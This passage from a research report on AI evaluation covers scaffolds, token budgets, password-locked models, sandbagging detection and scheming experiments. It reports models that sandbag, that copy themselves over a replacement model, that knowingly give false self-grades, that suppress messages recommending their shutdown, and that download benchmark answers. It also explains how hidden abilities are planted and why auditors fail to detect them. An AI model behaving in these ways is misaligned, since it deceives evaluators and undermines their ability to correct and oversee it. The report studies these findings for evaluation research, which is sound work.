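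This seems to conflict with the GAIA study, but METR made a different comparison. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR compared each product with a scaffold that already suited the model. Starace's 28-point gap is between the best and worst of three scaffolds, one of which had different tools.

The kind of task probably matters as well. A model can do most coding work with only a command line, but when a task depends on facts from the web, planning can't make up for poor search. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved almost the same number of 45 hard software problems when they removed either its file editor or its command line. (A harness is a complete scaffold with its tools and prompts.) Internet access had a much larger effect.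 In early runs with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

Liu and Han also ran the same model twice in the same harness, a control that earlier comparisons lacked. They tested seven models in Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. On the 45 hard problems, rerunning a model in the same harness changed a median of 13% of outcomes, and switching harnesses also changed 13%. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 problems, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

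Some pairings of model and harness did show large effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two on the larger set, apparently because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, so 34 of its runs ended there, and 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard problems. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks in several languages, a single model's score varied by up to 22.5 points across four harnesses, but GLM-5.1's varied by less than one.

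Liu and Han's results also suggest that switching off reasoning could have affected the GAIA comparison. When they turned reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in the two larger products. This evidence is weak because, with only 45 problems, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time.

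Scaffolds differ much more consistently in token use than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points in the share of tasks solved, but up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task. A fixed token budget therefore restricts some scaffolds more than others, and a comparison under a low cap may measure how fast each scaffold uses up its tokens.

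### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

Two years ago the scaffold seemed to matter more on coding tasks. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) noted that the best public scaffold nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. They fitted a "low-elicitation" forecast for that benchmark to 17 models in their own simple scaffold, which allowed 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For a "high-elicitation" forecast, they added the best public results. They expected scores to reach 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation by January 2026.

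The low forecast was too low. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists a score of 76.8% for Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, using the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The forecast was based on a different scaffold, so the comparison is rough, but the two scaffolds are about equally simple. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for models using more computation on each answer. Newer models probably do some of the work that elaborate scaffolds used to do.

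*Beyond the Model* (2026) found the same trend on SWE-bench Verified, where replacing mini-SWE-agent with a richer harness helped weak models more than strong ones. Starace found the reverse among Anthropic's models at GAIA's harder level. A strong model may need little help with a code repository but benefit a lot from better search, which would fit both results.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that agents' rankings are more robust than their scores to a change of scaffold. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga used agents in some scaffolds to choose a subset of tasks and a prediction formula, then predicted the full results of agents in a scaffold that had been left out. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and 90% of pairs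 of agents were in the right order. The predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores.

This is weaker support for stable rankings than it sounds, because Ndzomga tested whether a few tasks can stand in for the whole benchmark, and each "agent" was a model together with its scaffold. A direct test would run the same models in different scaffolds and compare their rankings. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 research tasks, and the order was the same in all three harness settings. With only three models, that could easily happen by chance. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which rankings reversed.

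In Starace's table, if the defective runs count as failures, the five models rank in almost the same order in every scaffold, with only Gemini and GPT-5.5 changing places. If those runs are excluded, Opus moves from third in ReAct to first in planner-actor-rater. The lower ranks are stable because the models there are far apart, so the scaffold matters most when comparing the leading models, which is the comparison people care about most.

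### Capability as a curve over tokens

A run can also fail because it reaches its token limit. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), using one ReAct-style scaffold throughout and allowing far more tokens than usual. They tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: command-line tasks (TerminalBench), software repairs (SWE-Bench Pro), advanced mathematics (FrontierMath), short-answer expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench). Each model attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions.

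The runs could last for 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, which is far more than a model can take in at once. So when the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, and after each one the software prompted it to refine the answer or try a different approach. To prevent endless loops, a smaller model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. Every run used summaries, so the study can't show how much they contributed.

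In one condition, the model was told whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer. In the other, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved", whether the answer was right or wrong.

McFadyen and colleagues present the results as curves. For tasks that are simply right or wrong, the height of the curve at t tokens is

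S(t) = runs with a correct answer within t tokens / all runs

If S is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. The table shows how much the average score rose between a typical published budget and the largest budget tested. Where published budgets vary, the table starts from the highest.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
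|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 1.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 8.3 | 15.5 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because their typical budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget and reports a gain of about 25% on these two benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. It reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam, where the budget stopped at 5 million. AISI doesn't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

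On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. They never got near 10 million, so this is little evidence of how they would have used that many. Without feedback, every HealthBench run ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a medical conversation has no code to run. A scaffold that gave the model medical references might produce a different curve.

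The curves may also exaggerate the effect of a low cap. McFadyen and colleagues counted how many of the long runs had succeeded by a given point, rather than running the models separately at each budget. A model told it has only a million tokens may work faster and submit earlier than one told it has ten million, so a separate run at the lower budget could score somewhat higher than the curve shows.

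### Why a cap removes the longest tasks first

The curves rise gradually because longer tasks need more tokens. Comparing the cheapest successful run on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would need, AISI found a relationship of roughly this form:

tokens needed ≈ k · hᵇ, with b between about 0.7 and 1.0

Here h is the human time in hours and k is the number of tokens for a one-hour task. In round numbers, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions and a week's work billions. (These figures rise a little faster than the formula allows, so they are only orders of magnitude.) Turned around, the formula gives the longest task that a budget of B tokens can cover:

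longest task ≈ (B / k)^(1/b)

If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens and b is 1, a budget of 2.5 million covers tasks of up to 75 minutes. With that budget, a model that could otherwise do ten-hour tasks would fail all of them, but its scores on ten-minute tasks would not change. In the earlier formula for a score, the budget lowers e almost entirely on long tasks, where e is the chance that the model uses an ability it has.

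AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For the best current models, this time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million, a sevenfold increase for a twentyfold larger budget. If the budget had been the only obstacle, the formula would predict at least a twentyfold increase, so many of the longer tasks must have been too hard for other reasons.

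In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised scores by roughly the same number of points. A run with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but a full evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

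A token cap also makes progress look slower. Suppose the best model in January can do one-hour tasks and the best model in July can do eight-hour tasks, so the horizon has doubled three times in six months. If the cap is too small for tasks longer than two hours, the measured horizon doubles only once, and progress appears a third as fast. AISI found a smaller effect among models from the past year, whose trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had previously estimated, with the smaller budget, that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would mean doubling about every 2.9 months, though the two estimates cover different periods.

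Newer models benefit more from large budgets mainly because they can solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues found less consistent evidence that newer models need fewer tokens for the same task. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

But a low cap does not always matter. METR worried that the 8 million tokens per task it had given Opus 4.5 in Claude Code were too few, so it repeated the test with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. Testers can check whether a cap is restricting their results by counting the runs that reach it. On TerminalBench, 34% of the runs without feedback used all 10 million of their tokens, and the scores of all six models were still rising at that point.

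### Feedback and the search objection

A model that has 999 attempts and reliable feedback on whether each answer is correct could find some answers by repeated guessing. In the formula for a score, this would raise g, the chance of credit on an item the model can't do. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason, but a model could still guess answers that are small whole numbers.

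The condition without feedback tests the objection, because a model that receives only the message "Your answer has been saved" can't use the grader to guide its search. The table shows how much the success rate rose from the run's first submission to its best.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +5.3 points | +7.5 points |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 |
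| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 |

The objection is serious for Humanity's Last Exam, where almost two thirds of the gain disappeared without feedback and models with feedback often tried a dozen short answers. Feedback had a much smaller but still significant effect on SWE-Bench Pro. On the other three benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded. A larger token budget improved results on FrontierMath by nearly the same amount with and without feedback, so a grader's help can't explain that improvement.

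Even in the runs without feedback, the scorer used the answer key to choose among the model's submissions. A run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct repair once they had found it. In a small trial, having a language model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

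Another problem with HealthBench is that its grader, GPT-4o mini, is imprecise. Its scores differed from those of two stronger models by about 0.24, where a full score is 1, and were too high about as often as too low. Such errors cancel out on average, as McFadyen and colleagues argue, but the best of several scores tends to be one that the grader has overrated, so some of the 12.7-point gain on HealthBench is probably noise. The grader was much more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

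McFadyen and colleagues also calculated how scores would change if they split one budget among ten independent runs and counted a task as solved when any run succeeded. The average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%, but someone without the answer key would still have to work out which run was right. On FrontierMath the average rose by only 3 points, and the three newest models did better with one long run.

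The cybersecurity results have no such control, because AISI ran those tasks only with feedback. The rise from 2 to 14 hours could include some help from the grader. That help was probably small, because the model has to find a hidden piece of text on the target system, which is hard to guess, and a real attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. For HealthBench, the score of the first or last answer is more useful, because a patient can't tell which of several answers is best.

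## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

The experiments described so far compare one protocol with another, so they can't show how much ability the better one still misses. Researchers can get around this by building the test model themselves. They train it to do a task well when a password is in the prompt and badly when it isn't, and then try to recover the good performance without the password. The score with the password tells them how much there was to find:

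share recovered = (S_method − S_locked) / (S_password − S_locked)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it, and 45% when the prompt contains worked examples instead, the examples have recovered 70% of the hidden ability. An elicitation method can also teach the model something, so the model sometimes scores higher than it does with the password, which puts the recovered share slightly above 100%.

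### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They distinguish possessing a capability from exhibiting it, much as others distinguish competence from performance. A model possesses a capability if it would do the task well under some reasonable prompt. A prompt that supplies the ability, such as one containing a French–English dictionary in a translation test, doesn't count.

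To create models that hide an ability, researchers fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on two sets of answers. The models learned to answer well when the prompt contained a password (usually "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't.

Fine-tuning on a single good answer, without the password, often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming, mathematics and finding faults in code. The multiple-choice questions of MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter carries less information than a written solution and is easier to memorise. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often scored well below their results with the password. This shortfall is a problem for anyone testing a model that is better at the task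 than every available demonstrator.

When there were no good examples, rewarding correct answers also recovered most of the ability in programming and fault-finding. It did much worse on mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

Training on a few of the weak model's own bad answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. This suggests that the locks were somewhat fragile, so part of any recovery may come from disturbing the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues think this explains only a small part of their results. They did not specifically try to make the locks resist prompts, and they consider their models poorly suited to testing prompting methods.

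### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) directly compared prompting with other methods. Few-shot prompting puts solved examples before the question. Prefilling means the tester writes the first words of the model's answer, such as a phrase committing it to the correct option. Activation steering changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it runs. The researchers also built a harder test model with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that changes both the model's activations and its answers when the password is missing.

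On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning whenever the evaluator has the necessary access.

Two later studies tested the released models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of four versions of Mistral 7B on questions where guessing would score about 25%.

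| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled reply | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five solved examples | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuning, small add-on | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

We can't calculate what share of the hidden ability each method recovered from these accuracies without the models' scores with the password. But the locked models had learned to give wrong answers, so a score above 50% means that a method recovered a good deal of the ability. Both prompting methods raised accuracy above 50% on models with the ordinary lock. On the circuit-broken models, solved examples did about as well as guessing, and the prefilled reply worked on only one of the two models.

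Fine-tuning looks surprisingly weak in this table, and the most likely reason is the small number of examples. Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Results also varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of up to 17 points.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) built eleven password-locked models and found that fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions. They also found that steering can work. The usual method adds a fixed amount to the model's activations in some direction, while theirs sets the activations along that direction to the value they have when the model is answering honestly. The difference matters because, with the lock they examined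 most closely, accuracy stayed low until the value had moved about 60% of the way to the honest one, and then jumped.

| Test model and task | Share recovered by the new steering |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple choice | 94–101% |
| Released Mistral locks (base, instruct), multiple choice | 94%, 99% |
| Released Gemma lock, multiple choice | 44% |
| Three locked programming models, programming | 92–105% |
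| Locked general-purpose model, programming | 39% |
| Released circuit-broken model, answer letter only | 89% |
| Same circuit-broken model, coherent text only | 35% |

An evaluator couldn't copy this method directly, because Le and colleagues took the honest values from the model running with its password. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28%.

### Why the programming tasks were harder

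Hofstätter and colleagues used two kinds of task that differ in answer format, difficulty and what the model learned to withhold, so comparing them can't show which of these differences made the prompts fail. The later results help a little to narrow this down.

The last two rows of the table above are the best evidence that format matters. Both used the same model and the same steering. Steering seemed to restore the ability almost fully when judged by the answer letter, but the text the model wrote was often incoherent, and counting only coherent text cut the share to 35%. A forced choice can therefore hide damage that would ruin a program, which has to be correct throughout. Le and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that had learned to underperform through rewards, with no password. Steering recovered at least 95% of the ability when the answer was a single letter. When the model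 wrote freely, steering failed in three of four training runs unless it was allowed to damage the model's fluency.

But format made no such difference with the ordinary password lock, where ability recovered as much in free answers as in multiple-choice letters. How the ability was hidden matters at least as much as format. In Niyigaba and colleagues' results, circuit-breaking alone lowered accuracy with five solved examples from well over 50% to near guessing, with the multiple-choice format unchanged.

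Open-ended tasks aren't harder for every elicitation method. Greenblatt and colleagues needed far fewer training examples for programming than for multiple choice, so long answers may hinder prompting but help fine-tuning.

There is less evidence on difficulty. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems of one difficulty level also unlocked the other levels, which is evidence against difficulty being an obstacle to fine-tuning. Testing whether it is an obstacle to prompting would require giving the same locked model the same programming problems in two forms, once as multiple choice and once as code to write.

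### Sandbagging and attempts to detect it

These models are meant to stand in for models that sandbag, which means strategically underperforming on an evaluation when they could do better. Ordinary failures and open refusals don't count as sandbagging. Niyigaba and colleagues distinguish two sources of sandbagging. A developer may instruct or train a model to underperform, or the model may do so because of goals or habits it picked up in training.

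Most of the evidence concerns the first source. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, points out that the paper that introduced the term "sandbagging" to this field used a system prompt that instructed the model to answer certain questions wrongly. In another study, the instruction was less direct. The model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

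*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well people can detect models set up to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

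Prompting misled the second team in particular. Some prompts, including ones unrelated to the task, raised the scores of the harmless models as much as those of the sandbagging ones. The unrelated prompts the team tried included Bible verses. A higher score after changing the prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging.

Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration from the test itself restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score after training wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. Training raised one sandbagging model's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by 13, so some of the gain from training was probably new learning. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to do this training routinely, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

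These tests do not show that deployed models sandbag. UK AISI checked the records of its past tests, across many models and tasks, and found no evidence of sandbagging, though it did find some mild refusals and some cases in which a model recognised that it was being tested.

### Whether planted concealment resembles the real thing

The main objection to the design is that a model trained to hide an ability may differ from one that underperforms without such training. A password lock can be a simple rule inside the network, whereas natural underperformance may depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked model has also just been trained to give the good answers. Both differences would make deliberately hidden abilities easier to recover than naturally hidden ones.

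Greenblatt and colleagues raise these points too. They reply that researchers know of too few natural cases to study them systematically. They also tried to make the lock less artificial. In one version, the model had no password but solved mathematics problems well in English and badly in Spanish, and a few good examples in Spanish still unlocked it. In another, they trained small models with the lock from the start, instead of adding it to a finished model. These models could also be unlocked, but it took two to four times as many examples. Even so, Greenblatt and colleagues say that we can learn less from their results about innocent failures of elicitation than about deliberate sandbagging. That is a large concession, because most of the failures described in this report so far, such as a lost answer or a plan that nobody carried out, are innocent.

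Later work strengthens the objection. Le and colleagues found that a steering direction taken from models told to underperform recovered almost none of the hidden ability in models trained to underperform, so success against one kind of concealment may not carry over to another. Training a test model can also damage its ability to converse. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published test models, each of which applied a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions. Some had been trained to reply with one word and gave no reason when asked to explain a decision, which a tester could easily mistake for concealment. Retraining by a different method restored much of the lost conversational ability.

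Another response is to study concealment that was not created for research. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to suppress politically sensitive facts, for example about the Tiananmen Square protests. The models usually gave false or evasive answers to the 90 test questions but sometimes answered truthfully, so they had at least some of the knowledge. Few-shot prompting, some kinds of prefilled text and fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty helped most, but no method removed all the falsehoods. This broadly agrees with the results from locked models. However, these models have no password that reveals what they know, so the researchers had to take their list of true facts from another company's model. When a censored model fails to state one of those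 facts, the test cannot show whether it is hiding the fact or never learned it. The concealment also still comes from deliberate training.

### What the design can establish about prompting

Locked models provide strong evidence that a reasonable prompt can fail completely on a model that has the ability being tested. In Niyigaba and colleagues' table, the circuit-broken base model scored 27% with five solved examples and 61% with a prefilled reply. An evaluator who tried only the examples would have concluded that the model was guessing.

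The design can also rank prompting methods by how much of an ability they recover when it has been hidden in a particular way. It can't provide a correction for ordinary models' scores, because the share a prompt recovers depends heavily on how the ability was hidden. If few-shot prompting recovers 70% of a planted ability, an evaluator has no reason to divide another model's few-shot score by 0.7.

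## Experiments on models told to pursue a goal and models left to choose

An evaluator looking for a hidden ability, such as writing a particular program, can prompt a model as strongly as they like. If the model writes a working program, it has the ability, as long as the prompt didn't contain the solution. In a test of propensity, the same prompting can produce the tendency that the evaluator wants to measure.

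Suppose the owner of a web shop tells an agent only that customers are complaining, and the agent hides the complaints from her. Hiding them is some evidence that the model tends to cover up problems. If she had written "Get complaints down to zero, whatever it takes", the same act would mostly show that the model can think of hiding complaints and will do so when an instruction seems to call for it.

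### Apollo Research's three prompts

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studies scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal that its developers or users don't want. It published a set of test scenarios in December 2024 and ran them on newer models in June 2025. In one scenario, an agent learns that its operators are about to replace it with a model that has a different goal, and it can copy itself over the replacement.

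Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares three kinds of prompt. The first, with a strong goal nudge, gives the model a goal, such as spreading renewable energy, tells it to make sure it achieves that goal in the long term, and adds "Nothing else matters." The second has no nudge and only states the goal. The third, used in one task, leaves out the goal too. That task was a quiz on which some models deliberately did badly to stop their developers from removing what the models knew.

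More capable models schemed more on average, with and without the nudge, but some newer models schemed significantly more than older ones on one task and significantly less on another. Testing only with the strong nudge would have missed an improvement between an early version of Claude Opus 4 and the version that Anthropic released. Under that nudge, their overall rates did not differ significantly, and the released version schemed less on four tasks and more on three. Without the nudge or without a goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one, with less scheming on five tasks and more on one. It still schemed more often than any model in Anthropic's smaller Sonnet line.

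Apollo Research originally meant the strong nudge to test capability. The instruction was supposed to override the model's own inclinations, so that a model would fail to scheme only if it didn't see that scheming would help. One scheming run shows that a model can reason its way to a simple scheme. But Apollo concluded that the rates mix ability with willingness, since a model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no better at it than one that schemes in 30%. The rates also mix the two when the prompt gives a goal without a nudge.

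Apollo Research considers the test with no goal its only clean measurement of propensity. That may be too strong, because the scenario still gives the model a reason to underperform, which the model may treat as a hint about what to do. In another test without a goal, Apollo asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging and told it that an honest grade would stop its deployment. In rare cases o3 knowingly gave a false grade. In others it answered honestly only because it had worked out that the request was a test of its alignment, so a good result is ambiguous too.

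That problem has since grown. Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo said it could not properly evaluate the model's alignment, partly because the model was strongly aware of being tested. The 2025 comparison is therefore better evidence about how prompts affect a test than about how current models behave.

### Twelve factors varied independently

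Apollo changed the instruction and kept most of the scenario the same. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) varied 12 features of the scenario independently of one another. They preregistered their research questions and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models in 11 environments.

In each environment, the model could do something "unsanctioned", meaning that it acted on its own in a way that broke a norm or went against what people intended. In one, it was an assistant choosing which workplace messages a chief executive should see, including one that recommended shutting the assistant down. In another, it was a spam filter that received a security alert about an AI. In others, it was a security analyst who could fail to report that an AI had tried to copy itself to an outside system, or it reviewed transcripts in which copies of itself had cheated. A language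 model judged each run against a written description of the act, such as suppressing the message that recommended shutdown.

Järviniemi and colleagues call six of the factors strategic because they should matter to an agent working out how to achieve a goal.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the system prompt | An instruction to avoid acts people would disapprove of |
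| A conflict between the AI's values and people's | An instruction to act independently or to consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Advice on how to reason |
| Human review of the AI's actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the act would achieve its purpose | The date |
| Whether the AI's reasoning is private | The name of the tag around the reasoning |

The statistical model is a logistic regression:

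P(unsanctioned act) = σ(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the factors, each c is the estimated effect of a setting, b is a baseline for the particular model and environment, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for capability. The effects add up on the scale of log odds. A factor that doubles the odds raises a 1% rate to 2% and a 33% rate to 50%. Researchers can use this scale to compare effects on common and rare acts. Percentage points are less suitable because a difference of four points means much more for an act that happens 1% of the time than for one that happens half the time.

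The factors with the largest effects were a stated goal, a conflict of values, an instruction to avoid disapproved acts, and an instruction about independence. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a conflict of values had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour. Threats had less consistent effects. This fits Kumar's finding, in the tests of forced answers, that a threat had almost no effect while an instruction had a large one, although Kumar measured accuracy.

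Järviniemi and colleagues compared the two groups of factors by measuring how much each group improved the fit of the regression. For example, if the strategic factors alone improved it by 60 units, the others alone by 50, and all twelve together by 100, the strategic factors would add 60 when entered first and 50 when entered second. The average is 55, so their share would be 55%. In the real data, their share was slightly over half, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It did not clearly rise or fall with capability.

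A stated goal counts as a strategic factor, but it is also an instruction, and a model may respond to it out of obedience. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of the behaviour comes from the models' own strategy. The share attributed to strategic factors would probably be lower if the stated goal were grouped with the other factors.

The study also doesn't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. The first versions of the environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers changed them until some appeared. This can bias comparisons. If researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat was irrelevant, because the original misbehaviour was partly due to chance. To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their changes on random combinations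 of factors and randomly chosen models. This makes the comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the environments remain artificial.

### Obedience and role-play

A model that schemes after reading "Nothing else matters" may just be following instructions. It may also be role-playing, since a scenario with a doomed AI, a revealing memo and an unguarded server resembles a familiar kind of story, and the model may continue it the way such stories usually go. In either case, the scheming would not reveal a goal that the model brings to its ordinary work. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critical review of scheming research, criticized much of this work as anecdotal and lacking clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. Without controls, researchers cannot tell whether a model is obeying, role-playing or acting on its own intentions.

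The AISI experiment has such controls, and the results give some support to the critics. Instructions in the system prompt fairly reliably changed behaviour in the instructed direction, as we would expect if the models were being obedient. Obedience explains the effect of value conflicts less well, since a conflict isn't an instruction, though role-play could still explain it. An agent that cared about the outcome should be less likely to suppress a message when doing so would achieve nothing, but whether suppression would achieve anything had little effect on the models. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models responded more to the most prominent parts of the story than to consequences. They add that they described the consequences more subtly than the conflicts and threats, which often took several paragraphs, so the models may have missed the consequences.

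The effect of a forceful instruction can also depend on the text around it. *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals* (2026), an unfinished draft, describes tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on 76 tasks that gave it a chance to do things such as evade shutdown, copy itself or deceive. The model did each task ten times under each of four prompts. One pair of prompts was short and generic. The other pair introduced the model as an assistant to executives at a financial company, and came from earlier research that drew on the prompts of real agents. The table shows the share of misaligned replies.

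| Surrounding prompt | Without pressure phrases | With pressure phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Short and generic | 78.4% | 55.3% |
| Executive assistant | 39.5% | 49.5% |

The phrases raised misalignment by 10 points in the realistic prompt and lowered it by 23 in the generic one. The additions to the generic prompt may have made the model suspicious, because telling it to skip ethical considerations and never refuse a command looks like an attempt to trick it. But the model remarked on such an attempt in only about 10% of replies, with or without the phrases, and misalignment still fell from 77.4% to 59.3% among the other replies. The model may have been suspicious without writing so. These results come from one model, and the two prompts did not receive identical additions. Still, they give reason for caution about the regression in the AISI study, which adds up separate effects. If a phrase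 changes behaviour in opposite directions in different contexts, a pooled estimate will average the two effects and may be close to zero.

One reply to the critics' objection is that deployed models receive forceful instructions too. A company might well tell a sales agent to hit its monthly target no matter what. If the agent then lies to customers, the fact that it was following instructions does not reduce the harm to them. For a company that writes such prompts, the strong nudge is a realistic test condition.

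I think this reply succeeds as a defence of testing under pressure, but it changes what the test is for.

Testing a model with an instruction such as "Nothing else matters" measures how dangerous it is to give the model that instruction. It doesn't show whether the model would scheme without it. Testers also need to use instructions that companies really write, and this one may be rarer in real system prompts than in research papers.

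### What counts as scheming

A single scheming rate can overstate or understate scheming, depending on which acts the scorer counts. Suppose the web shop's agent reads that its replacement will add hidden fees to every order. One model secretly deletes the replacement's settings, another finishes its work and writes in its report that the fees look illegal, and a third ignores the matter. A scorer that counts only secret sabotage gives both the second and third models zero, even though the second objected openly.

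The scorer can also report scheming where there is none. If the agent must list complaints in an initially empty file, and a program checks the file after every step, the agent will seem to be withholding complaints before it has written anything. More runs won't correct either error, because they recur every time. Reading a sample of transcripts would probably reveal both.

The AISI study includes an ambiguous count. In one environment, a user asked an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counted as unsanctioned. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless there was a conflict of values. When Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that models that didn't send the email had often asked the user for clarification instead. Asking may be a poor response to an urgent request, but it is hardly scheming,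 and it contributed to the study's finding that newer models are more sensitive to conflicts.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

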